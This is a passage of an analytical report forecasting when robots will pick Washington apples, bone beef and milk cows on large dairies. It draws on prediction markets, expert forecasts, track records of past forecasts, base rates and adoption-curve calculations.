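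Forecast dates for software are also unstable. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the latest large expert survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central dates in the 2030s. Any gap calculated from one of these dates could change by a decade within a year, even if nothing changed in robotics.

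### Robot questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' forecasts, has launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. The table includes forecasts from Metaculus questions such as *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The last row comes from *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a question on the prediction market Manifold.

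| What would have to happen | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Robots on the market build a personal computer on their own | August 2030 | June 2026 |
| General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 | December 2026 |
| A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video sells for under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | July 2026 |
| American consumers can buy Tesla's humanoid robot | May 2029 | October 2025 |
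| Someone develops a reliable general household robot | 49% before 2030 | December 2025 |

Subtracting the experts' 2050 forecast for office work from the 2032 forecast for house-building gives a meaningless gap, because different people made the two forecasts and the office forecast requires near-mastery of every office occupation, while the house-building forecast requires success at one job. The gap is minus 18 years, which would imply that robots will build houses long before software can do office work.

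House-building would still be the most informative of these events for farms. The work is heavy and varied, and much of it is outdoors, so robots that could do it by 2032 would be advancing much faster than farm machines have in the past. But only 16 people had made a forecast.

The forecast for when a robot will build a computer is less relevant to agriculture, because a robot could learn to handle standardised parts and still crush strawberries. The site lists those standardised parts as a reason to expect an early date and the need for millimetre-scale precision as a reason to expect a late one. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain listed connecting cables inside a PC among the tasks on which robots have significant limits even in the lab.

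The probability on Metaculus of a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn from video rose from 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Many robots already cost less, so the forecast depends mainly on whether one can learn from video. It could come true even if the robot worked too slowly to replace a paid worker.

### AI that directs human hands

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its writers call rough, argues that the lag could be short. They expect physical automation to start after cognitive automation, partly because robot data is scarce, and to go more slowly at first, because robots improve more slowly than AI software. But they also expect a feedback loop in which robots build more robots.

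In the first stage, AI directs human workers, watching them through phone cameras and microphones and advising them in real time. Forethought estimates that this could increase physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive, better organisation would make firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as software took over office jobs.

In the second stage, robots replace those workers. Forethought starts with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of building factories quickly, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double in roughly a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

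These estimates have no calendar date because they start when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. They would come true if the number of robots then doubled in about a year. The starting point is demanding for farms, since the hardest part of picking and boning would already have to be solved.

The payback calculation also assumes the robot works all year. If it worked only during an eight-week harvest, it would do about $37,000 worth of work a year and take 2.7 years to pay for itself. That would still be an excellent investment, but only if the robot were twice as productive as an average picker.

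The first stage could lengthen the lag on farms. Cargill already uses cameras to coach meat cutters, and similar software could help crews pick faster. In the Washington apple model, if the cost of picking a bin by hand fell by about 17%, the robot's break-even price would drop to zero. Forethought expects AI direction to double workers' productivity, which could easily lower costs by more than that unless wages also rose. Software could then plan nearly all the work on farms that use almost no robots.

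### Four speeds of change

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded several robot companies, argues for a long lag. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay from August 2026, describes four processes that people confuse:

- Researchers need 10 to 20 years to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can spread through the business press in about a year.
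- Software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption after it becomes a solid product, and hardware takes longer.
- A technology needs more than 50 years of use at scale to reshape the economy.

Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987. In 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. In an earlier post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls contributing 40 years before to a field that took 30 years to start becoming practical and is now central to drones and agricultural robots.

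One reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter and that generative AI might take 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", which people had also made in all the earlier cases.

The farm record partly supports Brooks. Milking robots have already taken longer than 20 years, but the tomato harvester took less than ten. Twenty years is therefore a reasonable guess for farm machinery, but not a minimum. All of the essay's examples are technologies that spread slowly, so they can't show how often others spread fast.

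Brooks's claim about software concerns businesses rebuilding their work around it, and most farmers and firms have not done that. ChatGPT's rapid growth therefore does not contradict the claim.

If the first lasting sale of a strawberry robot came in 2028, the rule would predict mass adoption after 2048. Robots picking half of a country's strawberries by 2040 would be clear evidence against the rule.

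### Robot bodies or robot minds

Forecasters also disagree about what holds robots back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died.

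Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Self-sufficiency requires far more than farm work does, so on either forecast, robots able to pick most crops should come earlier. This might not hold if AI becomes self-sufficient through some technology other than robots, which Cotra considers possible.

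Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because their AI is poor, as was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks their hardware also falls short, especially their hands. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out is also not economically viable, however good its software is.

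Farm tests provide evidence for both positions. In Beijing, people steering a robot picked strawberries better than the foundation model did with the same robot, so its body was probably good enough for some of the berries that the model couldn't pick. But the Australian team gave up on boning by remote control even though a person would have done the thinking. The breakdowns of Abundant's apple picker also fit Lee's point about repairs.

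Better AI may therefore be enough for some soft fruit, but beef boning probably needs better robot hardware too. Lee thinks that even if a prototype robot had all the characteristics of a human, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable machines. He expects specialised machines to do most of a job while people do the last few per cent, much as Dutch growers now share snack tomato picking with robots.

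Both forecasters would watch growth in the number of humanoids. Cotra would also watch progress in robotic hands and general-purpose robot software, and would move her dates later if the software stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would also watch the cost and repairability of humanoids. He says that a rapid rise in their numbers, even with mediocre hands, would be a sign that he is wrong. Output is already growing fast, but few buyers put humanoids to practical work, so this is still weak evidence against his forecast.

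### Forecasts by robot makers and banks

Company executives give the earliest dates. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review on their claims. In January 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said humanoids would match human-level ability that year. The article reports that the most advanced robots are still highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data, so his prediction was almost certainly wrong. Elon Musk has said Tesla could sell its humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, perhaps for as little as $20,000.

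Forecasts for later decades are mostly about the number of robots. Morgan Stanley projects nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050, according to the same article. *Robot Humanoid Diprediksi Lampaui Jumlah Manusia pada 2083* (Ginanjar, 2026) reports a study by American and European researchers projecting that humanoids could pass 10 billion and outnumber people by 2083.

If each robot lasts ten years, keeping a billion in use would require making about 100 million a year. Starting from 16,000 in 2025, output would have to double every two years until 2050. To meet the 2083 forecast, it would have to double only every three and a half years. Both rates are far slower than the current doubling every six months, so the forecasts are less absurd than they sound. Still, sustaining either rate for decades would require buyers who find useful work for the robots. A humanoid that greets customers in a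 shop would count towards either total without reducing the number of people who handle food.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, roughly 800 times the world's output in 2025. Brooks predicts instead that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, because cameras miss much of what people sense by touch.

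The word "pathetic" makes Brooks's forecast hard to score, and he allows that dexterity may improve markedly. Even if he is right, farms could get useful robots, because they can pick apples with a suction cup instead of a humanlike hand. Brooks expects successful "humanoids" to end up with wheels, simple grippers and sometimes suction cups.

### How well forecasts of AI software have done

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

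Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel made similar errors. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A 60% chance by 2040, spread evenly over the years, implies less than a 10% chance by November 2026.

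In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These results are strong evidence that forecasters have been too cautious about software, but they measure mathematics, programming and revenue, none of which depends on a machine handling physical objects.

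### How well forecasts of robots have done

| Forecast | Made | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies will sell milking robots by 1990 | 1988 | The first went on sale in 1992 | Too early |
| Robots will milk almost half of the herds in north-west Europe by 2025 | 2015 | They milked 37% of recorded Danish herds | Too early |
| Abundant Robotics will have positive cash flow by 2024 | By 2021 | It closed in 2021 | Too early |
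| Delivery robots will soon be everywhere | About 2020 | They are still far from common | Too early |
| No robot will carry parcels from a vehicle into homes before 2028 | 2018 | None does so yet | None so far |
| The easiest of 15 household tasks will take a robot a month or two, and the hardest a year or more | 2025 | A robot did 11 of them within months | Mostly too late |

Lee made the forecast about delivery robots after watching Starship's four-mile-an-hour machines carry lunches around a university. He thought no technological breakthrough was needed. Six years later, Starship is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin margins slowed its growth, and these are also problems for picking robots.

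Four of the six forecasts predicted too early a date, and all four concerned products or their adoption. Holson's, the only one to predict too late a date, concerned videos of single tasks. This suggests that recent AI has brought forward robot demonstrations but not sales. The list is short, though, and isn't a random sample, since robot makers issued most of the optimistic forecasts and people tend to remember broken promises.

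Brooks has the longest public record of predictions about robots. In 2018 he published dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he judged that two of his robot predictions for 2028 had already held. One was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before then. The other, about parcels, is in the table. He had found no convincing demonstration of either ability, let alone a product.

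These predictions were that something would happen no earlier than a given year, so each is wrong only if the event comes sooner and stays correct even if it never happens. Brooks also scores himself, although he says he was a little too optimistic overall. His record supports his scepticism about quick robot deployment better than it supports his specific dates. He expected a big new development in AI from 2023 but did not foresee that it would be language models, so his success with robots is no reason to trust him on software.

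Some older forecasts are too vague to score. Pew Research Center's *Predictions for the State of AI and Robotics in 2025* reports that a large majority of the experts surveyed expected major advances in both AI and robotics within about a decade. AI did make major advances, and robots improved too, but most fresh fruit is still picked by hand. A forecast that groups the two fields together can be right about "major advances" without predicting the gap between them.

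### Using one record to correct another

Todd's findings justify moving forecasts for software earlier. They also give some reason to expect earlier demonstrations of picking robots, since language models are starting to plan and supervise robots' movements. But they don't justify moving forecasts for picking robots earlier by the same amount as those for software, because a robot that picks well still has to be cheap, last through a harvest and sell.

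The record on robots justifies treating sellers' dates as too early. Milking robots were promised in two years but took four to reach the market, or seven if the count ends with Lely's Astronaut. A 2015 forecast had robots milking half of Danish cows within ten years, but at recent growth rates that will take 17 to 30. The waits sellers predicted were too short by a factor of roughly two to three.

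That is similar to the upper end of Todd's correction for AI company leaders, whose six-month predictions took up to 18 months to come true. Tripling a six-month forecast adds one year, while tripling a ten-year forecast adds 20 years. This does not mean that software will disappoint or that every robot forecast is too early.

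## Building a forecast from base rates and bottlenecks

Apple growers have heard repeated forecasts of commercial robots. Fruit Growers News (2018) described Washington growers adapting their orchards for Abundant's robot and preparing for commercial use. In December 2021, Ines Hanrahan, who directs the Washington Tree Fruit Research Commission, expected a commercially viable robot within a decade and probably sooner (Bernton, 2021). Four months later, industry leaders told Capital Press (2022) that widespread commercial use was three to five years away. Hanrahan could still be right, but the five years in the 2022 forecast are almost up.

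Reference-class forecasting starts from a set of similar past projects, whereas forecasts like these usually start from the project itself, such as what the engineers still have to fix. The forecaster finds out how long the past projects took, places the new one within that range and only then considers its details. Flyvbjerg (2006) calls this the outside view in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The method grew out of research on inaccurate demand forecasts for public works, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

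A base-rate forecast depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster chooses. *Reference class forecasting*, a review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, finds that the method's validity and limits are still open questions. For picking robots, the tomato harvester suggests a timeline of a few years, while the milking robot suggests decades. It is safer to use several cases and then ask which obstacles apply to the machine in question.

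### How long comparable machines took

| Technology | Development lag | Diffusion lag | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester, California | 2 years | 5 years | The loss of Mexican contract workers, after a decade of plant breeding |
| Cotton harvester, US | About 20 years | About 10 years | Plants whose bolls open together |
| Automatic steering, US corn | Unknown | More than 13 years | Farmers could add it to tractors they owned |
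| Milking robot, north-west Europe | 12 years | Not yet after 31 years | Herd size and the life of existing parlours |
| Pork carcass cutting | 12 years | Unknown | Probably space in working plants |
| Sheep boning, Australia | Not yet after 29 years | – | A rise in sheep prices |
| Orange-picking robot | Not yet after 25 years | – | Light and hidden fruit |
| Strawberry-picking robot | Not yet after 16 years | – | Speed and hidden berries |
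| Apple-picking robot | Not yet after about 40 years | – | Cost, damage and missed fruit |
| Beef boning | No working machine after nearly 40 years of research | – | Soft meat and curved bones |

Sheep boning counts as "not yet" because the manufacturers sold only 13 machines and then stopped. The lags for oranges, strawberries and sheep boning are measured from an early machine with a known date, so the true lags may be longer.

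The starting date for apples is debatable. Vougioukas and colleagues write that researchers showed robotic fruit picking to be feasible almost 40 years ago. Hanrahan (2026), in *Partnerships for Innovation in Agriculture*, dates the first fully automated apple picking to 2019, fifty years after growers founded the commission to drive automation. The Israeli company Tevel told Courtney in 2024 that it already had paying customers in Europe and South America, so the wait may be closer to ending there than in Washington.

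### Counting the machines that never arrived

Four of the technologies in the table have known development lags of 2, 12, 12 and about 20 years. Their average is 11.5 years, but the true average can only be longer, because this figure leaves out every machine that is still unfinished.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They keep those patients in the calculation for as long as they were observed. For machines, the share still waiting after t years is

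S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every year up to t in which a machine reached the market

Here n is the number of machines still waiting just before that year, and d is the number that reached the market in it. Beef boning has no starting date, because nobody has demonstrated it, and steering has no known development lag. That leaves eight cases:

| Years since first working machine | Still waiting (n) | Reached the market (d) | Share still waiting afterwards |
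|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 63% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 47% |

The count includes the strawberry robot for only 16 years, because its later outcome isn't known yet. The median wait for success is 20 years, compared with 12 among the successful machines alone. Nearly half of the machines have not succeeded after 20 years, and the data can't show whether they ever will.

A cruder method assumes a constant yearly rate. The eight machines waited a total of 156 years and four reached the market, so the rate is 4/156, or 2.6% a year. At that rate, a waiting machine has a 23% chance of reaching the market within the next ten years. Counting only the four successes, which waited 46 years in total, would raise that chance to 58%.

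The estimate rests on only eight cases. It also leaves out projects that failed before anyone wrote about them, so even 2.6% may be too high. Counting the apple robot from 2019 would give a rate of 3.3% and a ten-year chance of 28%.

### Half of Washington's fresh apples

The event to forecast is the first harvest in which robots pick at least half, by weight, of the apples Washington sells fresh. Today's share is essentially zero. *Industry Perspectives Apples* (2025), from the farm lender AgWest Farm Credit, reports that the harvest is entirely manual and that automated picking is not yet commercially viable.

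To pick half of the apple crop, robots would have to work on far more than half of the orchard acreage, because they leave fruit on the trees. If they pick 70% of the apples where they work, they would need to cover 71% of the acreage.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the first lasting sale in Washington | 2 years | 10 years | 27 years |
| From then until robots work on 10% of the acreage | 4 years | 9 years | 15 years |
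| From 10% of the acreage to 71% | 12 years | 14 years | 31 years |
| Total | 18 years | 33 years | 73 years |
| Date | 2044 | 2059 | 2099 |

The low value for the time until the first sale assumes that growers test a robot at the Yakima Valley site in 2027 and buy it for the 2028 harvest. The high value is the median wait at a rate of 2.6% a year.

The middle value comes from the cost of development. In *Optimism Building For Robotic Apple Picking*, Hammerich reports that Hanrahan puts this cost at $50 million to $100 million, most of which a company can't spend within three years. Courtney reports that advanced.farm raised $35 million over six years. At that pace, a company would take 9 to 17 years to raise the amount Hanrahan estimates, though one that builds on existing research could take closer to 9. Grants won't shorten that time much. In *2026 WA Tree Fruit Research Commission Grant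 Awards for Technology*, Beuhler and Hanrahan (2026) report that the commission approved $564,371 for six technology projects in December 2025, including $61,000 for a simple two-armed apple harvester.

advanced.farm's last trials show how much work remained. In 2024 its robot picked 2,500 apples an hour, compared with an average of 1,800 for a person. But it collected only 30% of the available Gala apples and damaged 12% of those it picked. One grower told Courtney that a $300,000 machine should pick at least 70% and damage no more than 5%.

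The Michigan State robot may be closer. Its two arms average four to five seconds per apple picked, and its developers hope for two to three, according to *USDA's next-gen apple robot targets 80 percent picking rate*. A start-up plans to bring it to market within the next few years. But the robot can't yet choose apples by ripeness, which matters in orchards that pickers go through more than once.

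The tomato harvester took about four years from first sale to reach 10% of its crop, and milking robots took about 15 years to reach 10% of Dutch dairy farms. The forecast's middle value for this stage is roughly halfway between the two.

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 10% to 71% takes about 3.1/r years, where r is the annual growth rate. The estimates use the growth rates of the cotton harvester (0.26), automatic steering (0.22) and the tractor (0.10).

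For a forecaster in the 2030s, a curve fitted to the first sales would be a poor replacement for these borrowed rates, because early data reveal little about the ceiling or the midpoint. In *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), the fitted midpoint of a simulated epidemic kept landing close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint had passed. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that fits to data from before the midpoint may fail completely or have wide errors. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, adds that fitted curves are often biased towards too low a ceiling. The forecaster should therefore use early sales of apple robots to inform r and evidence about orchards to set the ceiling.

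### What better AI can shorten

AI can speed up the perception, control and engineering work. Better vision should help robots find more hidden apples, and language models can already write much of the software that connects cameras to robot arms.

AI does little to shorten farming's growing and investment cycles. Washington's apples ripen only from August to November, which limits how much a harvesting robot can be tested each year. Software also can't make a tree bear fruit sooner or give a grower a reason to scrap equipment that still works.

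Fast progress could even delay purchases. Charlton and colleagues expect that if the first robots are unreliable, many growers will wait for much better ones.

A reasonable adjustment cuts the middle estimate of the wait for the first sale from 10 years to 6, and the high estimate from 27 to 18. The low estimate stays at 2 because it already includes the minimum number of harvests. The low, middle and high estimates for the second stage fall to 3, 7 and 13 years. If better vision also lets robots pick 80% of the apples, they need only 62.5% of the acreage, which shortens the last stage to 10, 12 and 27 years.

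This is a large correction, because a median wait of 6 years implies a chance of about 11% a year, more than four times the historical rate. The correction should be smaller if gripping and bruising matter more than software.

### Replanting and robot supply

Robots need suitable trees. For its planned 2025 trials, advanced.farm asked for vertical trellises on fairly flat ground, with rows 9 to 11 feet apart. V-shaped trellises, the other main system in modern orchards, are harder for robots because fruit also grows on the back of the canopy. Some growers report up to 30% more fruit from angled canopies, so they may keep planting them.

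Orchards also change slowly. In January 2017 Washington had 179,146 acres of apples, and growers had planted 35,573 of them in the previous five years, according to USDA NASS's *Washington Tree Fruit Acreage Report 2017*. That is about 4% of the acreage a year, including any expansion. Washington State University's budgets assume an orchard lasts 20 years, but 31% of the acreage was older than that. New trees yield nothing for three to four years and reach a full crop after five to seven.

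Suppose 25% of the acreage suits robots today, and that growers eventually use robots on 90% of suitable orchards. To cover 62.5% of the acreage, 69% must then be suitable. The years needed are

(69 − 25)/(4 × v) + 5

where v is the share of new orchards that suit robots and 5 is the wait for a full crop. If every new orchard is suitable, this takes 16 years. If half are, it takes 27, and if a quarter are, 49.

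These years overlap with the other stages, so replanting lengthens the forecast only when it takes longer than everything else. It raises the low total from 15 to 16 years and the middle total from 25 to 27. Growers could replant early, but Bernton puts the cost of a new orchard at $50,000 an acre or more. Converting 44% of the acreage would cost about $4 billion, nearly twice the value of the state's 2020 apple crop.

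This is also why a sudden labour shortage could not make growers adopt robots as fast as they adopted the tomato harvester, which took five years. Even with a good robot on sale, growers could quickly switch only the orchards that already suit it. On these assumptions, that is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 18% of the crop.

Robotic arms are unlikely to run short. At 40.5 acres per machine, as in the Washington cost study, covering 62.5% of the acreage would take about 2,800 machines with nine arms each. That is about 25,000 arms, or 4% of the world's 2025 output, and the demand would be spread over many years.

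The manufacturer's growth is a tighter limit. advanced.farm wanted 20 machines in orchards by 2027, and going from 20 to 2,800 in 19 years would take 30% growth a year. The world's stock of milking robots grew by 23% a year between 2000 and 2022, so it seems fair to add one year to the middle total and two to the high one.

| Years from the end of 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates only | 18 (2044) | 33 (2059) | 73 (2099) |
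| With better AI | 15 (2041) | 25 (2051) | 58 (2084) |
| With replanting | 16 (2042) | 27 (2053) | 58 (2084) |
| With robot supply | 16 (2042) | 28 (2054) | 60 (2086) |

### From dates to probabilities

The middle date of 2054 applies only if robots ever pick half of the crop, and they may not. Milking robots seem to be heading for a ceiling of about 60% of Dutch dairy farms. If apple robots also stopped at 60% of the acreage and picked 80% of the fruit there, they would harvest only 48% of the crop. Growers could also keep finding pickers they can afford. A reasonable guess is a 35% chance that robots never pick half of the crop.

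The low and high dates are also more extreme than they look. All three stages are unlikely to go as fast as their low values unless something speeds them all up together. Higher wages might do that, but other factors also affect the pace. I would therefore give a date as early as 2042 only about a 5% chance, assuming robots eventually pick half. Multiplying by the 65% chance that they ever do gives about 3% overall.

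### Beef boning and large dairies

The beef forecast is for when machines will do half of the boning in American plants. It needs an extra stage because no robot has yet boned a forequarter as well as a butcher. After allowing for better AI, middle values might be 5 years until one does, another 9 until a lasting sale, and another 18 until machines do half of the boning. The total is 32 years, which gives 2058.

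The nine-year estimate is slightly shorter than the twelve years for pork robots. The 18-year estimate is longer because pork plants still use robots only in some places, 23 years after the first full commercial system. But a few companies slaughter most American cattle, so adoption could go much faster if one of them committed to a machine.

Large dairies can already use milking robots, so their forecast includes no development lag. In 2021, about 3% of American dairies with at least 500 cows had them. If adoption follows either of the two plausible Dutch adoption curves, which level off at 100% and 60% of farms, half of these dairies will have milking robots around 2060.

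Even that may be optimistic. Paid labour on large farms cost only 12 cents less per hundredweight with robots than without. A cow gives roughly 240 hundredweight a year, so a dairy with 1,300 cows would save about $37,000 a year on robots costing $5 million. The farms in that comparison differ in other ways, but savings this small relative to the price suggest that better AI would do little to increase adoption. A shortage of milkers could have a much larger effect, because dairies mostly can't use the guest-worker visa. Parlours last about 22 years, so if robots replaced every one that wore out, half of large dairies would have them in 11 years.

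| Event | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lasting sale of an apple-picking robot in Washington | 30% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Robots pick half of Washington's fresh apples | Under 1% | 3% | 25% | 40% |
| Machines do half of the boning in American beef plants | Under 1% | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| Half of American dairies with at least 500 cows use milking robots | Under 1% | 5% | 15% | 25% |

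These are judgements based on a few cases, so a five-point difference between two rows means little. The contrast between the first two rows is much more reliable. A grower could well buy a working apple robot in the early 2030s and retire before robots pick half of the state's crop.

### Signs that should move the forecast

| What to watch | Latest value | Threshold | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
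| Apple robots working for paying Washington growers | None | The same model in three harvests running, with at least 20 machines in the third | The first stage is over, and half of the crop is about 20 years away |
| Share of ripe apples picked and share damaged, over a full season | 30% and 12% (2024) | At least 70% and at most 5% | The wait for a first sale falls to two or three years |
| Hourly cost of a Washington picker, with overheads | About $24 (2024) | $29, if a robot costs $300,000 | The robot breaks even, so use the cotton harvester's growth rate |
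| Share of new orchards that suit robots | Unknown, assumed to be half | Above three-quarters, or below one-quarter | About two years earlier, or more than 20 years later |
| Beef forequarters boned with no person cutting | None | A month of normal production at butchers' yields | The nine-year wait for a lasting sale begins |
| Large American dairies with milking robots | 3% (2021) | 10% by 2026 | Half of them by about 2035 instead of 2060 |

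Failure to cross a threshold is also evidence. If nobody has sold an apple robot in Washington by the end of 2032, the median forecast date for a first sale will have passed, and the forecaster should lower the yearly chance from 11% back towards the historical 2.6%.
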